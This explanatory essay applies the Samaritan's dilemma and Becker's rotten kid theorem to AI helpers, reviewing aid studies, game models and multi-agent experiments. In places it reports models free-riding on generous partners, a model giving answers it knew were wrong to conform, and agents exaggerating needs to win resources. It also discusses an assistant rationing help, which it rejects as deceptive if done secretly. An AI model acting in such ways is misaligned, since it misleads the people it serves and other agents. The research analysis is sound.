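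Raschky and Schwindt (2016), in *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, studied 5,089 major natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They found that past foreign aid weakened governments' incentives to protect their people, which made disasters more likely and more deadly. Flood walls and sound buildings, for example, can keep a storm from becoming a disaster. The effect appeared stronger in countries that were poorer or had weaker political institutions.

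The income effect should work in the opposite direction here, because a richer government can afford more protection. People in richer countries are also less likely to die in disasters. If aid nevertheless reduces protection, a likely reason is that governments expect to be rescued. The 2009 working paper *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma* allowed for both possibilities and found that, on balance, aid reduced protection against storms, but the results for floods and earthquakes were mixed.

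The weakness of these studies is that they use deaths and disasters to infer protection instead of observing it. Donors also give more to countries that are badly governed or exposed to danger, which would lose more people even without aid. The 2009 paper tried to address this by predicting aid from votes at the United Nations, oil reserves and natural gas production. The problem remains because oil and gas can affect how well a country prepares for disasters in ways other than through aid.

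### Why cash trials can't settle the question

Many people use trials of cash payments to judge whether help makes recipients idle. If a trial gives everyone the same sum regardless of earnings, recipients can't get more by working less, so the trial can measure the income effect but not the strategic effect.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the best-known recent American trial. A thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of two thousand received $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, or roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar they received.

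This result neither supports Buchanan nor counts against him, because nobody in the trial stood to lose the payment by earning more.

A better trial would give one group a fixed sum and another group help that shrinks as they earn more, with the amounts set so that both groups end up with the same help. The difference in work between the groups would be the strategic effect. If people behaved like the son who values his free time, a trial with only the fixed payment would miss more than half of the total fall in work.

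In poor countries, even the income effect is hard to find. *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that recipients worked less, possibly because a very poor household can use the money to make its work more productive, like the farmers who received a tractor in Sescon's example. This is good evidence against the claim that cash makes poor people lazy, but we can learn little from it about Buchanan's recipient, who would lose his help if he worked.

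### How large is the strategic effect?

The studies differ in what they test and in how easily something else could explain their results.

| Study | What it tests | Main result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altonji and colleagues | Income pooling | Parents offset less than 13 cents of a dollar | Parents plan for the child's later needs |
| Peters and colleagues | Efficient behaviour by selfish members | Children fall short of maximising family income | They don't expect parents to share out the winnings |
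| Hao and colleagues | Whether refusing help deters others | 3 points fewer dropouts per younger sibling | Other advantages of being born earlier |
| Deryugina and Kirwan | Strategic effect, mixed with the income effect | 10 per cent more expected aid, 2 per cent less spent on insurance | Aid replaces some insurance |
| Raschky and Schwindt | Strategic effect, against an opposing income effect | Past aid reduces protection against disasters | Donors favour countries already at risk |
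| Vivalt and colleagues | Income effect | 1.3 fewer hours of work a week | |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Mainly the income effect | No systematic fall in work | |

The farm study comes closest to isolating a strategic effect, and the effect is modest. If its estimates held for larger changes, doubling the aid farmers expect would cut their own spending on insurance by about 13 per cent and on fertiliser by about 8 per cent. By contrast, the strategic effect in the example of the mother and son cut the son's work by more than two-thirds.

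The son was certain of his mother's help, but a farmer gets disaster aid only after a disaster, and only if Congress acts. Deryugina and Kirwan also simulated farmers' choices, allowing for uncertainty about aid. In the simulation, a 10 per cent rise in expected aid cut spending on insurance by 7.8 per cent on average. Real farmers responded about a quarter as strongly, perhaps because they did not know how much aid to expect or were reluctant to depend on it.

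These estimates measure how people respond when they expect somewhat more or less help than before. Buchanan was worried about the difference in behavior between people who expect to be rescued and people who expect nothing, which could be much larger. Congress has never withheld aid for long enough to show how farmers would behave if they were sure none was coming.

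## What do the two results imply for AI agents that help others?

Buchanan's and Becker's arguments both rely on recipients correctly predicting what the benefactor will do. An AI assistant is an unusually predictable benefactor because its users can find out how far it will help by asking it as often as they like, whereas American farmers have to guess whether Congress will rescue them.

Neither economist wrote about machines, so any implications for AI are inferences from their results. An AI helper's altruism weight measures how much computing time or money the helper will spend to raise a recipient's payoff by a given amount. The recipient may be a person or another AI agent.

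### How an AI helper differs from a human one

AI companies publish how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company uses such a document at various stages of training Claude. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, acknowledges that the company's products don't yet fully reflect it. But a user can test a model directly by sending the same request fifty times and counting the refusals. An assistant therefore can't bluff users for long the way a soft parent could bluff her younger children.

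An assistant also usually acts last. It waits for a request and responds to whatever the user has left undone, which is discretionary giving. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", and gives this as a reason for strict honesty. The same reasoning applies to help. A model that gives in to one last-minute request will probably give in to similar requests from other users, so each decision works like a policy.

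A developer can also hold an AI helper to a rule more firmly than most people can hold themselves to one, because a user can't persuade the AI to drop a rule it has no power to change.

Other AI agents may exploit a generous helper more thoroughly than people do. Farmers took less advantage of expected aid than a simulation predicted, but an agent trained to maximise its own score could learn by trial and error exactly how much work it can leave to the helper.

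### A client and a helper

Suppose a client has 10 units of work to finish before a deadline, and each finished unit raises his payoff by 2. Doing a unit takes time and effort, which lowers his payoff by 1 if he does it, or the helper's by 1.5 if the helper does it. He does as much as he likes, and then the helper decides whether to finish the rest.

A helper with altruism weight α values a finished unit at 2α and loses 1.5 by doing it, so it finishes whatever the client leaves if α is above 0.75. The client then gets 2 for each unit he leaves and 1 for each unit he does, so he does nothing. He gains 20 and the helper loses 15, for a total gain of 5, compared with 10 if he had done the work himself. A helper with a weight below 0.75 would leave the work unfinished, so a client who foresees this does it all.

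The generous helper would also have preferred him to do the work. At α = 1, its utility is 10 if he does the work and 5 if it does everything itself. But at the deadline, its only alternative to doing everything is to leave the work undone, which is worth 0. If he asks a week early, the helper can refuse, but he can wait and ask again at the deadline. Lindbeck and Weibull's recipients do much the same when they spend their money before the giver decides.

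The result changes if the helper gives up less to help. If it gives up 0.5 per unit, the total gain is 15 when the helper does the work and 10 when the client does, so it is efficient for the client not to work. For the same reason, it is efficient for people to leave long division to a calculator.

But the client may also learn from doing the work. Suppose he gains skill worth 0.7 from each unit he does himself. The total is then 17 if he does the work and 15 if the helper does, so his idleness is wasteful again. He still leaves the work to the helper, because each unit is worth 2 to him if the helper does it and 1.7 if he does it himself.

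| Helper's cost per unit | Skill from doing a unit | Helper's altruism weight | Total if client does it | Total if helper does it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | Above 0.75 | 10 | 5 | Helper |
| 1.5 | 0 | Below 0.75 | 10 | 5 | Client |
| 0.5 | 0 | Above 0.25 | 10 | 15 | Helper |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Above 0.25 | 17 | 15 | Helper |

The waste arises because the client ignores the helper's cost, c, which is less than 1. The client should do the work himself when the skill is worth more than 1 − c, but he does so only when it is worth more than 1. As c falls towards zero, the two thresholds converge and his choice becomes efficient.

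Charging him c per unit would also solve the problem, however high c is. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), companies mainly sell AI help either by the amount of computing it takes or by subscription. A customer who pays for computing has a reason to do some of the work himself. A subscriber within his usage limit pays nothing extra for another request, so, like the client, he has an incentive to leave everything to the helper.

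Help that takes very little effort to give can still do harm if the client underrates what he would learn without it, or if his skill matters to other people. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a similar problem with checking an AI's answers. In its model, a person can accept an AI's answer or make the effort to work out his own. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and the effort uses up 2. Someone who would be right 85 per cent of the time then accepts the answer of an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, because the extra accuracy is worth only 1 point to him. That is sensible if all the harm from a mistake falls on him. If he is a doctor and most of the harm falls on his patients, he will accept the AI's answer too often.

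The client may also be an AI that cares about the helper. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that software agents may well meet copies of themselves. In the first example, where the helper's cost is 1.5, a client that gives the helper's payoff a weight above two-thirds does the work itself. Two copies therefore never waste effort in that example, because either the helper would refuse or the client cares enough not to ask. If the helper's cost were 1.2, however, copies with a weight of 0.7 would still have the problem, because the helper would care enough to finish the client's work but the client wouldn't care enough to do it itself.

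### Binding the helper

The helper with a cost of 1.5 would do better if it could make itself unable to finish the client's work. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a form of disarmament in which players remove some of their own options before a game, in steps the others can verify. There, each side gives up options to induce the other to continue, but the helper would gain from disarming alone, as long as the client could see that it had.

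Software can also make help conditional. In what Conitzer and Oesterheld call a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can sustain cooperation if each submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. But even a harmless difference in the code makes both programs defect. A more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move.

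An AI helper could apply the same idea to an AI client by reading its code and helping only if the client will do the work it can. This is the conditional policy that Buchanan's Samaritan needed. For now it is practical only with simple programs, because nobody can reliably tell what a large model will do by reading its weights.

Companies already offer a weaker kind of commitment. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a developer instructs an AI maths tutor to give an algebra student hints instead of the answer. The developer's instructions take precedence over the student's. This resembles Buchanan's remedy of handing the decision to an agent, but it binds only that tutor, so the student can paste the problem into another chatbot.

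A firm rule, like a gift fixed in advance, can't adjust when someone turns out to need more. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules for similar reasons. They make an exception where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation", which is close to Buchanan's argument. But their absolute rules concern dangers such as weapons of mass killing and attacks on power grids. They leave Claude to judge how to handle people's reliance on it, so in this respect Claude remains a discretionary giver.

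### An AI that shares out a budget

Becker's result is more promising for an AI that divides money or computing time among other agents after they have acted. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that could benefit from such an AI. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if both chose the same quality. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But if one drops to 6, it gets 10 and the other gets 6. Each has a reason to undercut the other until both choose 0, which is the only equilibrium and gives them 2 each.

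Now suppose the payoffs are hours of computing time, and a third AI has 10 more hours to share out afterwards so that both agents end up with the same amount. If both choose 7, the third AI gives each of them 5 hours, and each ends up with 14. If one drops to 6, the third AI gives it 3 hours and gives the other agent 7, so both end up with 13. Choosing 7 is now at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other agent does.

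But the third AI needs enough hours in reserve. If it had only 1 hour to share, an agent that dropped to 6 would keep its 10 hours, more than the 9.5 it would have had if both agents had chosen 7.

The conditions that Becker and Bergstrom identified can hold for money, and sometimes for computing time, but they often fail for other things.

| Condition | Holds for money or computing time if | Fails if |
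|---|---|---|
| The benefactor moves last | It keeps a reserve until the agents have acted | Agents need their whole share before they can start |
| It always wants to give to everyone | The reserve is large compared with what an agent can take | One agent can take more than it stands to lose in gifts |
| Every share grows with the total | It follows a rule such as equal shares | It keeps the gains or gives them all to one agent |
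| A unit is worth the same to every agent, whatever they do | Agents can trade units at a fixed price | Effort or timing changes what a unit is worth to one of them |
| It knows what everyone has and needs | It can check accounts and usage records | Agents hide their effort or misreport their needs |

Computing time differs from money because an agent can change how much good its next hour will do. If it stops one hour short of finishing its task, that hour will do far more good than an hour given to any other agent. An allocator that puts each hour where it does the most good will then favour that agent, much as Bergstrom's parent favoured the boy who bought the piano.

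Agents may misreport when the allocator relies on their own accounts. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a system in which an AI that does none of the tasks itself estimates how much quality each task would gain from more money, and an algorithm then divides the budget. In experiments, this preserved more quality than letting an AI divide the budget directly, especially when money was tight.

Agents competing for the budget would have a reason to exaggerate the value of their work. Suppose two agents share 10 hours, and each produces quality equal to the square root of its hours. An equal split gives each a quality of 2.24. If one convinces the allocator that its work is worth twice as much as the other's, it gets 8 hours and its quality rises to 2.83, but the other's falls to 1.41, which lowers the total.

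When effort is hidden, evening out can make matters worse, as it did when the mother ignored her son's effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think AI agents may also skimp on effort, partly because the companies that provide them want to keep costs down. They recommend paying by results.

In one experiment, the user could not see which of three language models had answered a request. Under the best contract, the user paid the provider 3 cents for a long answer. Short answers got a second inspection, and the user paid 47 cents for those judged good. This gave the provider a reason to use the strongest model, and the user's expected gain was 14 per cent higher than under the best contract without a second inspection. But paying by results leaves an unlucky agent with less, and Becker's benefactor would want to compensate that agent.

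### Machines that have to learn what people want

In an assistance game, a machine tries to serve a person's goals without knowing what they are, and learns about them from the person's actions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) contrasts this with employment, where the company's and the employee's interests differ from the start, whereas an artificial agent has no inherent conflict of interest with the person it serves.

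Buchanan's dilemma disappears in the simplest version of this game. If the machine has no payoff of its own, the client pays the 1.5 it spends on each unit of work, perhaps through his electricity bill. He takes that into account and does the work himself.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several people. In its main setting, each person first acts for their own reward while the machine watches, and the machine then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. The machine's role is like that of the head of the family in Becker's model. But here selfish people have a reason to mislead it, because it has to infer what they want and can't use money to compensate those who lose from its decision.

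Suppose two people in a shared office choose temperature settings while a machine is learning, and the machine then sets the temperature to the average of their choices. One likes 20 degrees and the other likes 24. If both choose honestly, the machine sets it to 22. If the second person chooses 28 instead, the machine sets it to 24, which is what she wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best exaggeration against a widely used family of learning methods, so people can't count on manipulation being too hard to calculate.

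A better method of inference would not solve the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard about procedures in which everyone has a best strategy regardless of what the others do. Every such procedure allows only two outcomes, lets one person decide, or chooses at random between procedures of these two kinds.

Their solution is to make people live with what they demonstrate while the machine is learning. Let β be how much this learning period matters to a person compared with the machine's later decision. In the office, suppose discomfort rises by one unit for each degree away from a person's ideal temperature. If the second person exaggerates by a degree, she adds one unit of discomfort, weighted by β, during the learning period and avoids half a unit later, so she is honest if β is above one-half.

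Fickinger and colleagues prove that, if payoffs are whole numbers no greater than M, any β above M keeps people honest under every procedure. When each person makes a single choice, this is because a lie reduces that person's payoff by at least β, and the machine's response can't be worth more than M. They call such a mechanism "collegial". A smaller β also helps. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote strategically falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1.

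Even honest demonstrations may reveal too little about people's preferences. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option is best for the pair, but neither would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a second mechanism in which the machine works with each person in turn and gives no reward for repeating an earlier choice. People then have a reason to reveal their second and third choices.

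The collegial mechanism works only if people get enough of what they want through their own work. A machine that does more for them makes that work matter less, which lowers β and makes it more tempting to exaggerate. Generous help may therefore reduce people's effort and also make them less honest about their needs.

### What developers say about reliance

Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. Claude may comfort a user who leans on it in hard times, but it should also make clear that it wants them to have other people to turn to.

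Askell and colleagues also think that relying on AI for information can be as healthy as relying on a good doctor, provided that people's trust depends on how reliable the AI is.

The client in the example would pass their test when the skill is worth 0.7 to him, because he gets 2 by leaving a unit and 1.7 by doing it. If the skill is actually worth 1.2 and he underrates it, he would get 2.2 by doing the unit himself, so on reflection he would not endorse leaving it. The test protects people from mistakes about their own interests. It doesn't address Buchanan's complaint that the recipient leaves the burden to someone else, though a company that charges for each piece of help has little reason to object to that.

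OpenAI's rules focus on personal relationships and decisions. The assistant may not form a relationship with a user that undermines their capacity or desire for human relationships. It should help people decide how to live instead of deciding for them. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a partner, and the approved answer helps the user think about what has changed.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists 27 properties that could help predict how AI agents will treat one another, including altruism, exploitability and credibility. It does not claim that any of them is desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. For example, when the client's first helper has an altruism weight of 1, the total gain is 5 if the helper can't credibly refuse and 10 if it can.

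Researchers could test altruism and exploitability separately. They could measure altruism by varying how much help the recipient needs, and exploitability by holding that need constant and varying whether the recipient created it on purpose.

### Should an assistant ration its help?

Many users would resent an assistant that tried to make them more diligent by refusing to finish their work, and with good reason. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Leaving work to the assistant is also often efficient when helping takes it little effort.

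An assistant also knows little about why someone is asking for help. A client who has left all 10 units undone may be lazy, ill or busy with a more urgent deadline. His effort is also a poor guide to his ability. In the formal model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people's effort can fall as their skill rises.

Secret rationing would be worse, because it would deceive the user. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to be open about any way it isn't helping fully, and OpenAI forbids its assistant to pursue its own agenda by steering users. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. With rival assistants available, a user who was refused help would often just go to another one.

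The objection is weaker when the user has asked for limits. Suppose a student tells an assistant on Monday to give him only hints, then begs for the answer on Thursday night. His earlier request is evidence of what he would endorse on reflection, but he is entitled to change his mind. He could resolve this conflict in advance by agreeing to a rule, such as getting the full answer only after one attempt. Unlike the son in the earlier examples, who never wanted his mother to commit herself, this student chooses the commitment for his own benefit.

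Limits on help are also easier to justify when helping one party harms another. A school may want evidence of what its students can do on their own, and an allocator with a fixed amount of computing time has to refuse one agent to help another.

In many other cases the assistant can change the form of its help without giving less of it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) argues that the main design problem is how to structure help so that people stay involved in the thinking. Suppose the cheap helper explains each unit as it works, which raises its cost from 0.5 to 0.6 and gives the client skill worth 0.4. The total gain is then 18, compared with 17 if the client does everything himself, and he has no reason to turn down the explanations.

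## What have studies of AI helpers found?

No study has yet isolated the strategic effect for an AI helper by comparing fixed help with help that shrinks as people do more. Researchers have instead studied AI helpers in simulated populations, in games between language models and in schools. Some of their results look like Buchanan's dilemma but have other causes.

### Simulated populations

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of AI in a simulated population of humans and AIs. A "Samaritan" AI helps everyone it meets, while a "Discriminatory" AI helps only people who cooperate. Pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. From time to time, a human compares his payoff with another agent's and may copy what that agent does.

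The intensity of selection, written β, measures how much payoffs matter when people decide whom to copy. Suppose a defector, who never contributes, compares himself with a cooperator who earns 1 less. He copies the cooperator 48 per cent of the time if β is 0.1, which is close to chance, but less than 1 per cent of the time if β is 5.

A human who meets a Samaritan AI gets b whether or not he cooperates, so he earns c more by defecting. The AI can still spread cooperation because some humans copy it. A Discriminatory AI encourages cooperation by changing humans' payoffs. If AIs make up a share s of the population, cooperating earns a human an extra sb on average and costs him c, so he gains by cooperating when s is above c/b.

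The paper's equations for a very large population give these long-run shares of humans who cooperate, when c is 1, 30 per cent of all agents are AIs and some humans cooperate at the start:

| Intensity of selection, β | Samaritan AIs | Discriminatory AIs, b = 2 | Discriminatory AIs, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0% | 100% |

Samaritan AIs do well when people give little weight to payoffs, and Discriminatory AIs do well when helping is valuable enough. In populations of 100 humans, where chance plays a larger part, Booker and colleagues found that Samaritan AIs produced more cooperation when people gave payoffs little weight (low β), and Discriminatory AIs produced more when people gave them a lot of weight (high β).

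Despite its name, the Samaritan AI does not test Buchanan's argument. Buchanan's recipient would work if nobody helped him, so help can make him idle. A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma defects whether or not anyone helps him, so a generous AI cannot make him behave worse. The Discriminatory AI is closer to Buchanan's concerns because it follows the conditional policy that his Samaritan needed but could not keep to. Its policy is fixed, and in the main model it always correctly predicts who will cooperate.

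*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) extends the comparison to a game in which one player proposes a split and the other sets the lowest offer they will accept. Under strong selection, Samaritan proposers have no effect, while Discriminatory proposers lead humans in both roles towards fairness.

Unconditional help also failed to change the behaviour of simulated human players in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024). In groups of five, each player can pay 1 into a fund, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally. A player gets back r/5 of what he pays in, so he gains by paying only if r is above 5. If some of the others are AIs that must always pay, he receives more money, but his own payment still brings him r/5, and the human players did not evolve to cooperate more.

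This result differs from the one for Samaritan AIs at low β, probably because Hintze and Adami's players copy strategies only from one another, never from an AI.

When players could control the AIs, they made the AIs pay and kept their own money. Only AIs that copied the player made players more cooperative. If a share s of the other four copy a player, he gains by paying when r is above 5/(1 + 4s). If half of them copy him, the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7. Copying works like a matching gift, and it requires the AIs to see exactly what the player does.

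In neither simulation does an AI help someone more because he has done less. The strategic effect therefore cannot arise in them.

### Language models among generous partners

Experiments with language models can measure how generous an AI helper is and how other AIs respond to generosity. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) studied the helper's generosity in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*. They assigned 225 agents, all copies of one model, to homes in nine city blocks that could each hold 50 agents. An agent's payoff was 1 if its block was half full, and lower if the block was emptier or more crowded.

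Suppose one block has 30 residents and another has 20. An agent that moves from the fuller block to the emptier one lowers its own payoff from 0.90 to 0.84, but its old and new neighbours gain a total of 1.38. It will move if its altruism weight is above about 0.04.

OpenAI's o3-mini never helped the group unless it gained too, and in 54.5 per cent of its moves it left the group worse off without harming itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped the group without any gain to itself in 53.8 per cent of its moves. The Gemini agents ended up with 25 in every block, the best possible arrangement, while the o3-mini agents reached 86 per cent of the best possible total payoff.

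Li and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models "altruistic optimizers". They call o3-mini, o1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B "adaptive egoists", meaning that these models become more altruistic when agents can post messages on a shared board. That description fits Qwen2.5-7B, whose share of altruistic moves rose from 0 to 22.7 per cent, but not o3-mini, whose share stayed at 0.

The percentages may also be based on few decisions, since 7 moves out of 13 would give Gemini's 53.8 per cent. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and the prompt asked every agent to consider the group's payoff as well as its own. The study's method is still useful for estimating something like an altruism weight, but the study has no recipients who could take advantage of an altruist.

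In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of models lived off a shared resource. Models set up as altruists sometimes harvested so little that they starved, and smaller models often survived longer when set up to be selfish.

The experiment that comes closest to testing Buchanan's argument puts models of different generosity in the same group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them pay into a fund over ten rounds. If the fund held less than 120 units at the end, the players might lose everything they had kept. A fair share of the 120 was 20 units each. Grok 4.20, a model from xAI, usually paid in about 35 when it played with copies of itself.

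Some other models took advantage of this. In a group with five Grok players, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 also contributed less than 20, while Qwen3-235B did not reduce its contribution.

However, paying less was not wasteful here. Gemini and Claude stopped paying once the fund was full, when another payment would have helped nobody. Luna paid less from the start, which looks more like the behaviour of Buchanan's recipient, but the group lost nothing by it if the Grok players were going to overfill the fund anyway. Huynh and colleagues caution that they did not randomise how much the Grok players paid early on, so they cannot say that those payments caused the others to pay less.

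In another part of the experiment, the five partners were simple programs that paid the maximum in every round. Luna paid 4.5 units on average, and Claude Haiku paid 15.3. This was a case of committed giving, because the partners would have paid the same whatever the model did. Finding the strategic effect would also require partners who pay more when the model pays less.

Most of the models were poor stand-ins for selfish recipients. Four of the five paid in about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. After the experimenters told Claude Haiku that only its own final cash mattered, its payments in the game without risk fell from 18 units to 0.3. Both economists' arguments assume selfish recipients, so a test of either one has to make the recipients' goals this explicit.

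Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a result that sounds more like Buchanan's in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. They put one or two bots that always gave everything into groups of ten playing a public goods game, where the other players were language models. Without the bots, the models' contributions fell from round to round. One bot roughly stopped the fall and two reversed it. But the models also gave less relative to what they expected from the rest of the group, which Hu and colleagues call moral hazard.

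That gap can widen even if no model gives less. Suppose every model gives half its money. Without bots, each model gives the same share as the others in its group. With two bots in the group, the others give 61 per cent on average, so a model that predicts this correctly and still gives half is 11 points below its own prediction.

Studies of "loafing" among models have a similar problem. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) showed models wrong answers from simulated colleagues. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100 to 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing. But the models often worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one. That saves no effort, so conformity explains the behaviour better than loafing does.

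*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that output per agent falls steeply as teams of models grow. The paper attributes this to the models' tendency to give similar answers rather than to loafing. An extra model adds little even if it works as hard as the rest.

### People who get help from AI

Studies of people who use AI helpers have mostly looked at learning. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. One group practised maths with only textbooks and notes. Another could also use a chat program based on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. A third had a version that gave hints instead of answers. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute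 sessions in autumn 2023.

According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the chat program improved students' practice results by 48 per cent and the hints version by 127 per cent. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the chat program did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had it. The hints version largely prevented this loss.

Students used the chat program as a "crutch", so they practised less maths themselves and learned less. This differs from strategic dependence, which means doing less because help will make up the difference. The students had no AI in the final test, so expecting its help is unlikely to explain why they did badly there.

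Students may have relied on the chat program strategically during practice, because those who left more work undone could get more help from it. The trial cannot show how much this mattered, because no group received the same help regardless of how much work its members did. It compared two forms of help, and the hints were a kind of tied help because they were useful mainly to students who kept working.

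The two problems also need different remedies. A person who is only counting on the AI will go back to work once he knows that no help is coming, but a student who has missed the practice still won't be able to solve the problem.

Other trials give mixed results. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a Stanford review published in November, found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. The review found some uses of AI more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) in Education Week. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

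The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improved students' work while they could use it, but had mixed effects once they worked alone. Many of the studies it covered were short, and some consisted of a single 20-minute session. People may need longer than that to learn how much an assistant will do for them, and until they find out, they have no reason to leave work undone.

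*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All of them reported benefits, but the audit found them unreliable. A single well-designed trial, such as the Turkish one, is better evidence.

Economic experiments measure effort more directly. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens to keep or contribute. People who could not use AI contributed 7.39 tokens if others in the group might be using it, compared with 9.53 if nobody could. In a second game, where the lowest effort in the group determined what everyone got from a shared project, they chose 10.4 hours of effort instead of 12.62.

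In the second game, participants expected less effort from others when AI was allowed, so they do not seem to have been relying on colleagues with better tools. The experiment therefore found a different effect from the one Buchanan described, in which the recipient does less because he expects more help.

Atella-Suri and Kube also describe a 2025 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which automated AI co-workers lowered trust and effort in teams, even when the AI did better than human workers. Part of the drop in effort could be strategic, since people can slack when a strong teammate will cover for them. But the teams also had more trouble coordinating, which could lower effort even if no one relied on the AI.

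People do not always put in less effort when they work with machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studied groups of humans and artificial agents playing a game like Huynh and colleagues', and found that humans in the successful groups contributed more early in the game. This is weak evidence against dependence, though, because groups are more likely to succeed when people contribute more.

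### An experiment that would isolate the strategic effect

An experiment could keep the amount of help constant by pairing participants. Each person has 20 pages to transcribe in an afternoon and earns $1 for every page finished, whether he or an AI assistant finishes it. One member of each pair knows that the assistant will wait until he stops and then do half of the remaining pages. The other takes part later and learns at the start that the assistant will do a fixed number of pages, whatever he does. That number is the same as the number it did for his partner. A third group has no assistant.

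Suppose that transcribing e pages is as unpleasant as losing e²/20 dollars. Selfish participants who understood the rules would then behave as follows:

| Help from the assistant | Pages he does | Pages the assistant does | Pages finished | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | $5.00 |
| A fixed number of pages | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 | $12.50 |
| Half of what he leaves | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | $11.25 |

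The assistant does 7.5 pages in both groups that have an assistant, so the 5-page difference in people's own work between those groups is the strategic effect. This example has no income effect because every dollar is worth the same to the participants. With real people, the experimenters could measure an income effect by comparing the group with fixed help to the group with no help.

Participants would need several rounds to learn how the assistant behaves. If they had only one, finding no difference might mean they had not understood the rule.

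A final session without the assistant, announced beforehand, would distinguish lost practice from strategic dependence. Suppose the people who had received help adjusted to their need now worked as hard as the others. They had only been relying on the assistant if they did equally well, but had also lost practice if they made more mistakes.

The same experiment would be simpler with language models, because a model that starts every session afresh cannot get out of practice, and the experimenters could run thousands of sessions. They would have to give the model a reason to save effort, for example by charging it for computing time.

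*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a way to measure how real assistants respond to need. Claude Opus 4.8 learns that it has about 12 minutes left, nearly all of which it needs for its own task. Another agent then sends it a message written at one of five levels of distress, and the model either replies or continues its work. If a helper gives more time to agents who sound more distressed, a recipient can get more help by exaggerating, without working any less.

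Becker's theorem needs a separate test, since none of these experiments has an AI that shares out money after others have acted. Suppose two agents have $20 each and an AI has another $20 to give them. One agent can take $5, but doing so costs the other $11. If the AI gives each of them $10 whatever happens, a selfish agent takes the $5 and ends up with $35 instead of $30. If the AI evens out their totals afterwards, taking the $5 leaves the agent with $27 instead of $30, so a selfish agent should not take it. An agent that understood this rule, cared only about its own money and still took the $5 would be evidence against Becker's prediction.
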